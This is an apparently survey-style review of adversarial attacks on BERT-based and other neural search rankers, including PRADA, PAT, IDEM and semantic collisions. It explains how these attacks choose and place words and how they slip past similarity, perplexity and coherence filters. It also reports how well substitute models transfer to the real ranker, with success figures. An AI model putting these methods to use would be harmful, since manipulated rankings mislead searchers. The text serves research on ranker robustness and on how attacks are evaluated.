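Changes can also cluster in one place. Wu and colleagues gave their keyword-stuffing baseline the same 50-word budget as PRADA. In their example, the baseline repeats the same three query words again and again in a page about the Japanese government, while PRADA's edits are scattered over the text.

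Attacks can still succeed under a tight cap on how much text they change. Karmakar and colleagues report success rates of up to 91% for their best method, which changes a single word.

### Synonym sets from counter-fitted vectors

To preserve meaning, PRADA replaces a word only with words close to it in a vector space built to represent synonymy. The space comes from *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016), which used lists of synonyms and antonyms to adjust existing word vectors. Before the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

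The adjustment minimises the sum of three costs. With the settings that Mrkšić and colleagues chose, and with u and v for two words' original vectors and u′ and v′ for the adjusted ones, the costs are:

- max(0, cos(u′, v′)) for each pair of antonyms, which pushes them apart until their vectors are perpendicular;
- 1 − cos(u′, v′) for each pair of synonyms, which pulls them together;
- max(0, cos(u, v) − cos(u′, v′)) for words that were close neighbours originally, which discourages the method from separating them.

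A pair of antonyms with a cosine of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the loss, and a pair of synonyms with the same cosine adds 0.3. After the adjustment, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" are no longer among the nearest neighbours of "expensive", while "costly" and "pricey" still are.

PRADA looks up each word it wants to replace in this space and admits a candidate v only if

cos(w′, v′) ≥ 0.5,

where w′ and v′ are the two words' counter-fitted vectors. The attack also caps the number of candidates per word.

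Counter-fitting doesn't fix every error. Mrkšić and colleagues list eight word pairs that their original vectors wrongly represented as near-synonyms. The method corrected four, including "south" and "north", but not "dinner" and "breakfast" or "groom" and "bride". It used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so it could adjust many words only indirectly.

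A larger problem is that most neighbours in the adjusted space are not synonyms either. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that an attack had replaced in news articles. They classified the neighbours with WordNet, a database of English word senses. On average, the 30 contained:

| Type of neighbour | Average number |
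|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used in the article | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting had removed the antonyms, as intended, but almost none of the remaining words were synonyms. The figures may make PRADA's substitutes look somewhat worse than they are, because its minimum cosine similarity would exclude some of the 30 words, and WordNet doesn't record every acceptable substitute. Still, Chiang and Lee describe the words in the last row as mostly unrelated to the original.

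The second row reflects a limitation of any method that gives each word a single vector or a single list of synonyms. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in one sense, but not in "I highly recommend it". A hand-made dictionary doesn't solve this if the attack ignores the context. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements from an attack that takes its synonyms straight from WordNet, and only 20% matched the sense of the original word.

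Raising the minimum cosine makes replacements safer but leaves fewer to choose from. Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers that, like PRADA, uses counter-fitted vectors and a threshold of 0.5. They raised its word and sentence thresholds to levels at which people generally agreed that the meaning was unchanged, and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The drop may not be as large for rankers, where gaining a single place can count as a success, but PRADA uses the same word threshold that proved too loose in that study.

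Limits that compare each new word only with the word it replaces can't detect disagreement between neighbouring words. In an example that Wu and colleagues use to illustrate their task, "Enhanced bibliography for this entry" becomes "Heightened bibliography to that entries". Each new word is related to the one it replaces, but the phrase now has the wrong preposition, a singular "that" before a plural noun, and an adjective that English speakers don't use of bibliographies.

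### A minimum sentence similarity

PRADA's formal goal also limits changes to the whole text by requiring Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε, where Sim is the cosine similarity of the two versions' sentence-encoder vectors. However, the published algorithm never checks this condition. It relies on the cap and the synonym sets, and Wu and colleagues measure similarity afterwards.

They use an encoder that averages word vectors before processing them further, which makes it fast on long documents but also dilutes local damage. To see how much, consider a simplified encoder that does nothing but average. Suppose every sentence of a document has the same average vector u, of length 1, and an attack replaces a 15-word sentence with gibberish whose average is a perpendicular vector of length 1. If the sentence makes up a share r of the text, then

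similarity = (1 − r) / √((1 − r)² + r²).

| Text compared | Share replaced | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 100% | 0 |
| A passage of 58 words | 26% | 0.94 |
| A page of 1,129 words | 1.3% | 0.9999 |

The page would pass any practical threshold even with a sentence of gibberish in it. Averaging the similarity scores of separate sentences, as Wu and colleagues also do, helps only a little, because a page with 74 intact sentences and one of gibberish would still score about 0.99. The lowest sentence score would reveal the damage because it would be 0.

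Their baselines show the same weakness in real documents. Four of them replaced 13% of the words in web documents with random words, and average document similarity stayed between 87% and 91%. Three of these four averages would pass a 90% threshold. Choosing the nearest word in an ordinary vector space instead of a random one raised similarity by only about three points.

Many attacks on text classifiers compare the original and changed text only within a window around the changed word, so that the rest of the text doesn't dilute the effect of a bad replacement. According to Chiang and Lee, two well-known attacks use seven words on each side. The check still depends on what the encoder treats as similar, and Chiang and Lee found that neither word nor sentence similarity reliably excludes replacements that change the meaning.

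A similarity threshold also means different things in different papers. Wu and colleagues report document similarities of 95.2% and 93.2% for PRADA on their two collections, but Karmakar and colleagues measured less than 90% for the same attack on the TREC queries. One-word edits scored about 0.98 in the latter comparison, partly because they leave nearly all of the text unchanged.

### Likelihood under a language model

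A language model can catch phrases like "that entries", because it estimates how probable each word is after the ones before it. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e^(−log P / n), where P is the probability a language model assigns to the text and n is the number of words. If every word has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Lower values mean more predictable text.

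PAT's objective includes a log-likelihood term, but PRADA's does not. *VerTox* (2026), a paper on a newer attack, argues that repeated word substitution can make a document less fluent and therefore detectable by a simple perplexity filter.

Perplexity misses some problems. Language models tend to give repeated words a high probability, so a clumsy trigger that just repeats itself can have low perplexity, as Liu, Kang and colleagues note. A false statement can also be as predictable as a true one. For example, "a winter's day" is good English even where it makes the sentence false.

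Local damage also has little effect on the perplexity of a long text, because perplexity averages over all n words. If a page of 1,129 words has a perplexity of 30, replacing 15 words with a sentence whose perplexity is 3,000 raises the page's perplexity to only about 32, assuming the other words stay equally predictable. The same replacement in a 58-word passage, also starting at 30, raises it to about 99. A filter that scores whole pages would probably miss the change, while one that scores each sentence would find it easily.

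Measured fluency also depends on the choice of language model. *Led to Mislead*, from 2026, uses GPT-2, a model from 2019. Text with low perplexity under GPT-2 may still be improbable under a current model or seem unnatural to a careful reader.

Rule-based grammar checkers offer another test. Morris and colleagues found that 38% of the changes made by two attacks on classifiers introduced grammatical errors, and they used a checker to reject such changes during the search. But Chiang and Lee found that the checker these attacks use misses most wrong verb forms. PRADA produces errors of this kind, such as changing "did japan have" to "did japan has" in one of its examples.

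### Fitting an inserted sentence to its passage

An inserted sentence can be fluent and still have nothing to do with the text around it. For example, a search query that asks about volcanoes reads well by itself but looks strange at the top of a passage about taxation.

PAT's next-sentence term is meant to prevent this. It comes from one of BERT's training tasks, in which the network receives two pieces of text and estimates the probability that the second follows the first in a real document. In PAT, N(d, t) is the probability that the trigger t follows the passage d. But the main experiments put the trigger before the passage, which reverses the order used in the formula.

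Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, check the order that the reader sees. Their attack, IDEM, has a language model write sentences of up to 12 words that connect the query to the document, and tries each one at every sentence boundary. If A is the text before the inserted sentence s and B the text after it, the coherence score is

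½ [N(A, sB) + N(As, B)].

The first term measures how smoothly the new sentence joins the text before it, and the second measures how smoothly it joins the text after it. Because the score is an average, one smooth join can offset a bad one. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give the same result as two scores of 0.5.

IDEM also shows how an attack can combine limits. The language model writes the candidates without any ranking objective, so they are usually fluent before the selection begins. The attack rejects those that are too long and chooses among the rest by

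α × coherence + (1 − α) × relevance,

after rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1. A substitute ranker supplies the relevance score, but the attack uses no gradient to write the sentences. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 for documents ranked between 51 and 100, and to 0.1 for documents at the bottom of a list of 1,000. The hardest targets therefore get the weakest protection against incoherent text.

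A next-sentence score doesn't measure whether the inserted sentence is true or agrees with the passage. A network can often tell real continuations from unrelated text by topic alone, so a sentence on the right topic may score well even if it contradicts the previous sentence. A trigger can also outscore the alternatives when it is only slightly less odd than they are. In an example from Liu, Kang and colleagues, the full version of PAT still puts a made-up word before a passage about the French and Indian War.

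The two penalties make PAT considerably less effective. Liu, Kang and colleagues used a substitute model to build triggers for passages from the bottom of lists of 1,000, and attacked a cross-encoder with them. With both penalties, 15.2% of the passages reached the top 100. The figure was 20.4% without the likelihood penalty, 29.4% without the next-sentence penalty, and 33.4% without either.

A higher success rate can come from looser limits instead of a better search. Among attacks on classifiers, TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, the genetic algorithm did better.

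## Experiments with full access to the ranker

In a white-box attack, the attacker can test every candidate edit on the ranker itself before publishing anything. Researchers have moved documents dozens or even hundreds of places this way by adding a small amount of text. A page that gains a query word may deserve a slightly higher rank, so a rise is most clearly an error when the added words have nothing to do with the query. In 2020, Song and colleagues therefore banned the query's words from the inserted text.

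### Nonsense that outscores real sentences

Song and colleagues call their texts semantic collisions, meaning that the texts are unrelated to the query but the model scores them as if they matched. An ordinary adversarial example instead changes the model's output while keeping the text's meaning.

Their target was Birch, a 2019 ranker that retrieves 1,000 news articles with a form of BM25 and reorders them with the help of BERT. Birch never passes a whole article to BERT. It has BERT score each sentence separately against the query, and the article's final score is

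γ · BM25 + (1 − γ) · Σ κᵢ S(q, xᵢ),

where S(q, xᵢ) is BERT's score for the i-th sentence, and γ and κᵢ are weights. The score of an inserted sentence therefore doesn't depend on the article around it. An attacker can optimise the sentence for the query alone and put it in any article.

The experiment covered 50 query topics and used articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. For each topic, Song and colleagues took irrelevant articles that Birch had ranked between 900 and 1,000 and inserted a collision into each. They excluded from the collisions the query's content words and the 500 to 2,000 vocabulary words that the model scored as most similar to the query. The insertions therefore gave BM25 no new query words to count, and the attack couldn't succeed just by naming the topic.

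The collisions came from three versions of the softmax mixture and beam search described earlier. The first had no fluency constraint. The second added a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and restricted part of the text to very common English words to lower the perplexity further. The third built the text word by word from a language model's predictions.

| Version | Length in tokens | Articles reaching top 10 | Articles reaching top 100 |
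|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip baseline | 30 | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| No fluency limit | 30 | 49.9% | 86.7% |
| Penalty and common words | 60 | 20.6% | 69.7% |
| Language model's suggestions | 35 | 12.3% | 60.6% |

Collisions generated without a fluency limit moved half of the articles from the bottom of the list to the top ten. BERT gave these collisions an average score of 1.62, compared with 1.34 for the highest-scoring real sentences. The other half probably stayed outside the top ten because their BM25 scores and remaining sentences still lowered their rank.

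The fluency limits cut the top-ten rate by more than half. Song and colleagues suggest that the search topics, which are short phrases with narrow meanings, leave few fluent texts to choose from. In the third version the limit comes mostly from the shortlist of likely words, because the explicit penalty has a weight of only 0.015.

The second version is fluent only in the sense of having low perplexity. Suppose a search engine discards every text whose perplexity under GPT-2 exceeds a threshold, set to catch 90% of the collisions. This filter would also discard 0.8% of real text when the collisions have no fluency limit, 13.7% when they come from the language model's suggestions, and 29.3% when they are padded with common words. The padded text is therefore the hardest for this filter to catch, although any reader would notice its strings of "the" and "of".

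Song and colleagues used BERTScore, which here runs from −1 to 1, to check that the collisions were unrelated to the queries. They compared the collisions with the query and its other top sentences. The best real sentences averaged 0.17, and the three kinds of collision averaged between −0.48 and −0.11.

### A few tokens at the front of the page

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom in 2022. The attacker could use any token in BERT's vocabulary, including the query's words, and the only limit was 20 tokens. They trained one BERT ranker on ClueWeb09 and another on MS MARCO passages. For each query, they attacked ten random documents from each half of a list of 100.

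The experiments used 200 queries for ClueWeb09. The results labeled TREC-DL come from 1,200 queries, of which 1,000 are MS MARCO development queries and only 200 are from the TREC test set.

Three tokens at the start of a passage lifted it from below rank 50 into the top three, on average. Three other tokens pushed high-ranked passages down to between ranks 94 and 100. Randomly chosen tokens had far less effect.

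On ClueWeb09, five tokens shifted documents by "around 80", which is probably a percentage of the largest possible shift rather than a number of places. Documents drawn at random from ranks 51 to 100 have an average rank of 75.5, so even if they all reached first place, the average gain would be 74.5 places. A shift of 80% would be about 60 places.

The effect grew quickly with the first few tokens and then levelled off. One token produced a shift of 46 on the same scale, seven produced more than 90%, and 20 came close to the maximum. Promotion and demotion were about equally easy.

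Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect on passages to passages being shorter. Three tokens are a noticeable share of a passage with about 58 words, while five tokens are only 1% of the 512 that BERT can take from a long web page. Even so, those five tokens moved most pages across more than half of the list.

### Why the start matters

In these experiments, the tokens were at the beginning of the document. Wang and colleagues also tried the end, the middle, random positions, and the positions with the largest and smallest gradients on ClueWeb09. The beginning was much more effective than any other position. Truncation doesn't explain the difference, because all six positions were in the part of the page that the ranker processed.

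They suggest that BERT rankers may treat words near the beginning of a document as more relevant, but leave testing this to later work. Another possible explanation is that these words are the closest to the query, since a cross-encoder receives the query and document as one text.

Later research suggests that cross-encoders do not inherently favor the start of a passage. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped search questions by where the answer appears in its passage, then compared how well different models ranked the right passage. It used NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards relevant results near the top of the first ten. One of its three cross-encoders scored 93.5 when the answer began within the first 100 characters and 94.5 when it began after the first 500. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a widely used dense retriever, fell from 85.2 to 71.1 over the same range. The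 other two cross-encoders were nearly as steady as the first, including on passages of 500 to 1,024 words.

The benchmark used real answers in ordinary prose. A ranker could recognise a real answer anywhere in a passage and still give too much weight to a few stray words at the start. The benchmark therefore weakens Wang and colleagues' explanation but does not contradict their measurements. Their rankers were also older and smaller than some of those in the benchmark.

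Training data may account for some of the preference. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned dense retrievers on data in which the relevant content appeared at different positions. Each retriever did best near the position its training data emphasised, while training on evenly spread positions made performance vary less by position. According to earlier research cited in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, relevant content in MS MARCO is concentrated near the beginning of documents.

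A secondary result from the IDEM attack, which places each sentence using coherence and a substitute ranker's score, fits this account and involves cross-encoders. Chen and colleagues counted where IDEM placed sentences in documents ranked between 51 and 100. It put 83.9% of them at the start when the substitute had learned from the rankings of a model trained on MS MARCO, but only 22.3% when the substitute had learned from the Natural Questions dataset. The coherence score worked the same way in both cases, so the change must come from the substitutes' scores.

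The start is also not the best position for every document. In the 2026 experiments by Karmakar and colleagues, a word placed at the start raised the rank of 56.6% of documents on a BERT ranker, while the same word at the best of 20 positions raised the rank of 91.0%.

### Words that work for many queries

Wang and colleagues also ran a global attack, which uses one set of tokens for every query in the collection instead of new tokens for each query and document. The search is the same, except that each step uses the gradient from all the queries. The global tokens moved documents less than tokens chosen for a single query, but much more than random tokens. An attacker with such a set could add the same few words to every page without knowing what people will search for.

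Some words also recurred when the attack chose tokens separately for each query. On ClueWeb09, "acceptable" lowered document scores for many unrelated queries. It appeared both when the attack added tokens at the start and when it replaced the tokens with the largest gradients, and the global attack also found it. Words about natural disasters, such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane", raised scores for many different queries.

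Wang and colleagues then took the five words that recurred most often in the separate demotion attacks and added them to top-ranked documents. This lowered the documents by 83 positions on average, compared with 79 for the five tokens chosen by the global attack, which searches directly for a universal set. The difference is small and could be chance. But the global search can miss the best set because it is greedy, replacing tokens as long as the average score improves, and because it optimises scores rather than ranks.

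It is unclear why these words have such an effect. They are not common in the collection, and they have low mutual information with the relevance labels, meaning that their presence is a poor predictor of whether a document is relevant. A ranker that had learned a crude rule from its training examples should favour words for which the rule often held.

In both collections, many of the promoting words concerned nature, religion, ethnicity or medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that this pattern could come from BERT's original training on general text or from the search data, since about 24 of the 200 ClueWeb09 queries concerned diseases, 14 ethnicity and eight nature. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations because both rankers started from the same BERT model. Training a different language model on the same search data would be one way to separate them.

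About half of the promoting tokens were words from the query. Wang and colleagues expected this and treated it as a check that the search worked. But it also means that part of the attack is small-scale keyword stuffing, and the random tokens used as its baseline almost never include a query word. A fairer baseline would add the query's own words. Chen and colleagues ran that comparison in 2023, with gradients from a substitute model, on documents ranked between 51 and 100. Adding the query text to the start brought 86.9% of them into the top ten, compared with 81.3% for the attack by Wang and colleagues.

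The demotions and the recurring words that have no link to the query are better evidence of a fault in the ranker. Adding "acceptable" to a good page doesn't make the page a worse answer.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their texts are less natural than those from attacks that use synonyms. They accepted this because they also wanted to find which words recur, and requiring fluent text would have hidden some of them.

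### One word, compared with many synonyms

Karmakar and colleagues asked in January 2026 how much an attacker could achieve with a single word. Their attack uses the gradient only to help place the word, not to choose it.

The inserted word is the "query center", the vocabulary word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the average of the query's word vectors in the counter-fitted space. For a one-word query this is the query word itself, but for a longer query it may be a word that isn't in the query. If a query has k words with perpendicular vectors of equal length, their average has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them. With four such words the cosine is 0.5, so the attack would choose a word from outside the query if that word's cosine with the average were above 0.5. The paper doesn't report how often the inserted word came from the query.

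The experiments used the TREC queries from 2019 and 2020, with 100 BM25 passages per query. The target models were a BERT cross-encoder and monoT5. For comparison, Karmakar and colleagues reran PRADA with the target model's own gradients, partly because they lacked the computing power to train a substitute.

| Ranker and queries | Success rate, one word | Success rate, PRADA | Places gained, one word | Places gained, PRADA |
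|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | 91.0% | 96.7% | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| BERT, 2020 | 87.1% | 97.7% | 9.5 | 20.1 |
| monoT5, 2019 | 65.2% | 69.8% | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| monoT5, 2020 | 59.5% | 59.6% | 8.0 | 7.4 |

On BERT, PRADA had a higher success rate than the single-word attack and moved passages up more places, about twice as many on the 2020 queries. It also changed far more text, altering 12% to 14% of each passage, or about seven or eight words in a passage of average length. On monoT5, the two attacks performed nearly equally, although the single-word attack changed only 1.1% of the text.

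The two attacks differ in the kind of change they make as well as the number of words. PRADA may only replace a document's words with near neighbours in the counter-fitted space, while the one-word attack adds a term chosen to match the query. That freedom could explain much of the one-word attack's efficiency. The added word also makes the passage look slightly more relevant, so some of these promotions are less clearly errors than those PRADA achieves with true synonyms.

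MonoT5 resisted both attacks better than BERT did. The one-word attack's success rate was about 26 to 28 points lower, and PRADA's was 27 to 38 points lower. The reason is unclear from this experiment, since the two rankers differ in their underlying language model, the form of their output and their training. One clue is that PRADA changed just 3.6% of the text on monoT5 for the 2020 queries, or about two words per passage. It keeps a replacement only if the document's rank improves, so few of the synonyms it tried can have helped.

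The query sets are small, so a difference of a few points between the attacks may mean little. PRADA's 96.7% on the 2019 queries matches the result Wu and colleagues reported for the original attack, but they used a substitute model and full web documents, so the match doesn't confirm either result.

The gains were also much smaller than in the 2022 experiments, where three tokens lifted passages from below rank 50 into the top three. The 2022 attack could add more words, and it chose them from the whole vocabulary by their effect on the score. The number of words is probably not the only reason for the difference, because a single token chosen in the same way on ClueWeb09 shifted pages by 46% of the largest possible distance, which would be about 34 places. This comparison is rough because the rankers and collections differ.

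### The middle of the list moves most

A document's starting rank affects its chance of rising. Karmakar and colleagues divided the ranked list into bands of ten and measured the success rate in each, using the 2019 queries. For both rankers, documents ranked between about 40 and 80 were the most likely to rise. They call this range a "Goldilocks zone". They suggest this is because passages near the top already have scores close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too far from the query's meaning for one word to help.

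The spacing of the scores could produce the same pattern. An attack succeeds if the document's score rises by more than the gap to the next document above it. An increase of 0.05 gains a place when that gap is 0.03 but not when it is 0.10. If scores are closer together in the middle of the list, documents there will rise more often, even if the added word raises scores by the same amount everywhere. Comparing the average score gain in each band with the average gap would distinguish the two explanations.

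An average gain of 13 places would move a document from rank 60 to rank 47, which may matter for a later stage of the search system but not for someone looking at the first page of results.

### What carries over to a real attacker

*EMPRA* describes white-box attacks as useful for research and for building more resilient models, but impractical in the real world because attackers rarely have the access they require. This is true of commercial search engines that keep their rankers private, though many smaller systems could use a published model. Chen and colleagues, for example, attack a cross-encoder that anyone can download. If a company deploys such a model without further training, an attacker who identifies it has full access to the ranker.

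When a white-box attack on a private ranker succeeds, it shows that a harmful edit exists. The ranker makes the same mistake whoever wrote the text, so its developers can use the result to find words and positions it is oversensitive to. A failed attack shows much less, because the search may have missed an edit that works. On Birch, for example, the HotFlip baseline brought no articles into the top ten, but a better search with the same access and the same banned words brought in half of them.

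Song and colleagues tested whether collisions built for one model also fool another, though only on paraphrase detection and on choosing replies in a conversation. In the paraphrase test, 64.5% of the unconstrained collisions for one BERT model also fooled a second BERT model trained with a different random seed. None fooled RoBERTa, a model of similar design with different initial training. In the conversation test, where both models came from the same pretrained network, 71% to 77% of the collisions also fooled the second model. An attacker without access to the target may therefore do nearly as well as one with full access if their own model is closely related to it, but may otherwise fail completely.

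The success of Wang and colleagues' ranking attack also depends on the substitute model. Chen and colleagues tested the attack with two substitutes, one trained on the target's rankings for 6,837 queries and the other on its rankings for only 200. Of the documents that started between ranks 51 and 100, 81.3% reached the top ten with the first substitute and 33.2% with the second. For documents from the bottom of lists of 1,000, the figures were 61.5% and 9.0%.

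Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Song and colleagues needed 10 to 60 seconds to generate a collision on one consumer graphics card, a GeForce RTX 2080.

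## Experiments with a substitute model

An attacker who can't see a ranker's parameters can train a copy of it, called a substitute model, and compute gradients on the copy. Two attacks from 2022, PRADA and PAT, do this against BERT-era rankers. PRADA tests each changed word on the target model before keeping it. PAT generates its trigger using the substitute alone, so its success depends much more on how good the copy is.

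### Why a copy's gradient can work on the original

The substitute's scores don't have to match the target's, as long as its gradient points in roughly the same direction. Let ∇f be the gradient of the target's score with respect to one token's embedding, and ∇g the gradient of the substitute's score. To first order, moving the embedding a short distance δ along ∇g changes the target's score by

δ ‖∇f‖ cos θ,

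where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The score rises whenever that angle is less than 90 degrees. With a cosine of 0.5, the attacker gets half the gain that the target's own gradient would give. The length of ∇g doesn't appear in the formula, so the substitute can score documents on any scale.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.04 of zero. The substitute's gradient is therefore unlikely to match the target's closely enough to be useful by chance. The substitute has to learn in training to respond to some of the same input changes as the target.

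Choosing a word requires a more accurate gradient than taking a small step does. In the earlier example, the old word has the embedding (1, 0) and the target's gradient is (0.5, 2). Suppose the substitute's gradient at the same point is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the target's.

| Candidate | Gain estimated on the target | Gain estimated on the substitute | True gain on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
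| a | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| c | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The attacker picks b, which raises the document's score by 0.6, less than a would have. The substitute does better here than the target's own estimate, which favours c, but only by luck. Even so, a substitute can be wrong about the best word and still lead the attacker to a helpful one.

The two models' gradients should agree to some extent, because both learn to score relevance from similar data and often start from the same pretrained network. Earlier work on images also supports this. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) reported that changes computed on a known image ranker also worked on an unknown one. The evidence for text is more mixed. In Song and colleagues' paraphrase test, for example, collisions often fooled a second BERT model but never fooled RoBERTa.

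Researchers usually judge a substitute by how closely its rankings match the target's, but this is only indirect evidence that its gradients match too. Two models can rank the same 100 documents identically, yet changing one word in a document can affect their scores differently.

### How PRADA trains and uses its substitute

Wu and colleagues send queries to the target model and record its ranking of 100 documents for each. They treat the first result as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant. The idea comes from pseudo-relevance feedback, an established search technique that assumes the top results for a query are relevant. The method needs only the order of the results, not human labels or scores.

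The substitute g then learns by minimising the hinge loss

max(0, β − g(q, top result) + g(q, other result)),

averaged over the queries. The loss reaches zero once the target's top result leads the others by at least β. A document that the target puts second counts the same as one it puts 90th, so the substitute gets no direct information about the order of ranks 2 to 100. All the documents that PRADA attacks come from that part of the list.

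The substitute otherwise has favourable conditions. Both models start from the same pretrained BERT and are trained on queries from the same MS MARCO collection, the target on the training queries and the substitute on the test queries.

PRADA attacks a document by running the search described earlier on the substitute model. It selects up to 50 tokens in a document, or 20 in a passage, shifts their embeddings in three steps of projected gradient descent without the projection, and picks the closest synonym for each.

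PRADA uses the substitute only to propose these words. It puts the first synonym into the document and queries the target model for the new rank. If the document ranks higher than its best rank so far, PRADA keeps the synonym; otherwise it restores the original word. It then moves on to the next token.

Because of this check, the finished document can't rank below the original, and the attack succeeds if just one proposal moves the document up even one place. If each of 50 proposals had the same independent chance p of doing this, the success rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^50, which is 96.7% when p is only 6.6%. Real proposals are not independent, but the calculation shows that a high success rate doesn't require an accurate substitute.

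### PRADA's results

Wu and colleagues attacked 1,800 texts in each collection. They also ran a white-box version that used gradients from the target model itself and was otherwise the same.

| | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the substitute | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Words changed with the substitute | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Success rate with the target's gradients | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Words changed with the target's gradients | 4.4% | 10.2% |

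The paper reports the percentage of words PRADA changed, 4.0%, but not the number, which would be about 15 per text. This estimate relies on the keyword-stuffing baseline, which overwrites 50 words, or 12.8% by the same measure. That suggests an average text of about 390 words, roughly what fits into BERT's 512 tokens. If the percentage referred to full pages, which average 1,129 words, PRADA would have changed about 45 words.

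For documents, the success rate varied with starting rank. It was 84.5% for ranks 11 to 20 and 87.5% for ranks 91 to 100. Each band of ten ranks contributed the same number of documents, so the other seven bands must have averaged about 99.8% to give the overall rate of 96.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lowest-ranked documents may be too irrelevant to promote.

These figures count any rise of at least one place, and the paper gives no average gain. In its one detailed example, a page about the Japanese government climbs from rank 60 to 35, a large rise that still leaves it well short of the first page of results.

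Full access to the target added 0.1 percentage points on documents (about two of the 1,800) and 3.0 points on passages (54 of 1,800). Wu and colleagues conclude that the substitute imitates the target well enough. As a ranker, the substitute scored an MRR@10 of 34.7 on documents and 33.1 on passages, compared with 38.1 and 34.4 for the target.

The comparison probably understates the value of the target's gradients. On documents, both versions have success rates so close to 100% that the metric hardly distinguishes them. Both also test every word on the target, which filters out bad proposals whichever model's gradients produced them. The share of changed words is more informative. With the target's own gradients, PRADA changed 10.2% of the words in passages instead of 7.8%, so more of its proposals must have passed the test. Those extra replacements may have moved the passages further up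 the ranking, which the success rate would not measure.

Wu and colleagues also kept BERT as the substitute when attacking two neural rankers with quite different designs. Conv-KNRM uses a convolutional network to compare short phrases in the query and document, and Duet combines word matching with a comparison of whole-text vectors. On documents, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time against Conv-KNRM and 95.7% against Duet, changing about 3% of the words.

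PRADA still queried the ranker under attack after every word, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of its success to these queries. Such queries can keep the success rate high even when the gradient is a poor guide, so the two figures don't measure how well gradients transfer between unlike architectures.

### How PAT copies its target

PAT makes no such checks, so Liu, Kang and colleagues put more work into the substitute model. They imitated two publicly available cross-encoders, one built on BERT-Large and one on MiniLM, a smaller language model. They drew the training data from the targets' rankings for 6,980 MS MARCO queries.

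For each query, they took the top 25 passages and four others from further down. This gives 300 pairs within the top 25, and another 100 that pair each top passage with each of the four. The substitute learns to score the higher-ranked passage of each pair above the lower one. There were about 2.7 million pairs across all queries. Unlike PRADA's training data, these pairs contain information about the order of passages within the top of the list.

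When Liu, Kang and colleagues raised the number of pairs from about 400 to about 1,000 per query, the substitute's MRR@10 on MS MARCO fell in all 12 settings they compared. They suspect that the larger sets contain too many easy pairs, which lead the substitute to overfit.

Training the substitute as a ranker before the imitation began helped. Without this step, a substitute trained on the 25 + 4 selection shared 72.3% of its top ten results with MiniLM on the TREC queries. Training it first on some of MS MARCO's own training data raised the overlap to 77.0%, and so did training it first on Natural Questions, a separate collection of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. An attacker therefore doesn't need the target's training data, and the attack experiments used the Natural Questions version.

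The introduction to the PAT paper reports an MRR@10 of 89.9 for the imitation of MiniLM, compared with 90.1 for the target, and an overlap of 77.2% in the top ten. No single substitute achieved both figures. The one used for the attacks scored 89.9 with an overlap of 77.0%. An overlap of 77.2% occurs only for substitutes prepared on MS MARCO, whose MRR@10 was 88.4 at best. The difference in overlap is trivial, and the test covers only 43 queries.

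The substitute's 77% overlap with MiniLM is about as high as the overlap between a ranker and a retrained version of itself. Liu, Kang and colleagues trained two BERT rankers with identical settings but different random seeds, and the two shared 75.3% of their top ten.

Some of this agreement arises because rankers that are good at the same task agree on many results even without imitation. The substitute that copied MiniLM shared 68.6% of its top ten with BERT-Large, compared with 71.3% for the substitute that copied BERT-Large itself. Overlap in the top ten is also weak evidence of agreement at the lower ranks, where PAT's targets start.

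### How far PAT's triggers carry over

PAT generates a trigger that makes the substitute model score a passage above an anchor. In the experiments, the anchor was the three top-ranked passages joined together. Liu, Kang and colleagues took the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 100 TREC queries and put a six-word trigger at the start of each passage. In their best example, about a volcano's eruptions, the passage rose from rank 998 to first.

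According to the paper's introduction, nearly 98% of passages ranked 995 to 1,000 rose, and nearly 40% reached the top 100. The complete attack did not do that well against either target. The detailed results come close to both figures only for versions without one or both of the penalties that keep the trigger fluent and connected to the passage. With both penalties removed, 97.6% of passages rose on MiniLM and 40.0% reached the top 100 on BERT-Large. The complete attack gave these results:

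| Ranker that the substitute copied | Ranker under attack | Passages that rose | Reached top 100 | Reached top 20 | Average places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 93.8% | 21.6% | 7.2% | 417 |
| MiniLM | BERT-Large | 47.2% | 19.4% | 7.0% | 316 |
| MiniLM | MiniLM | 92.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 373 |
| BERT-Large | MiniLM | 92.8% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 269 |

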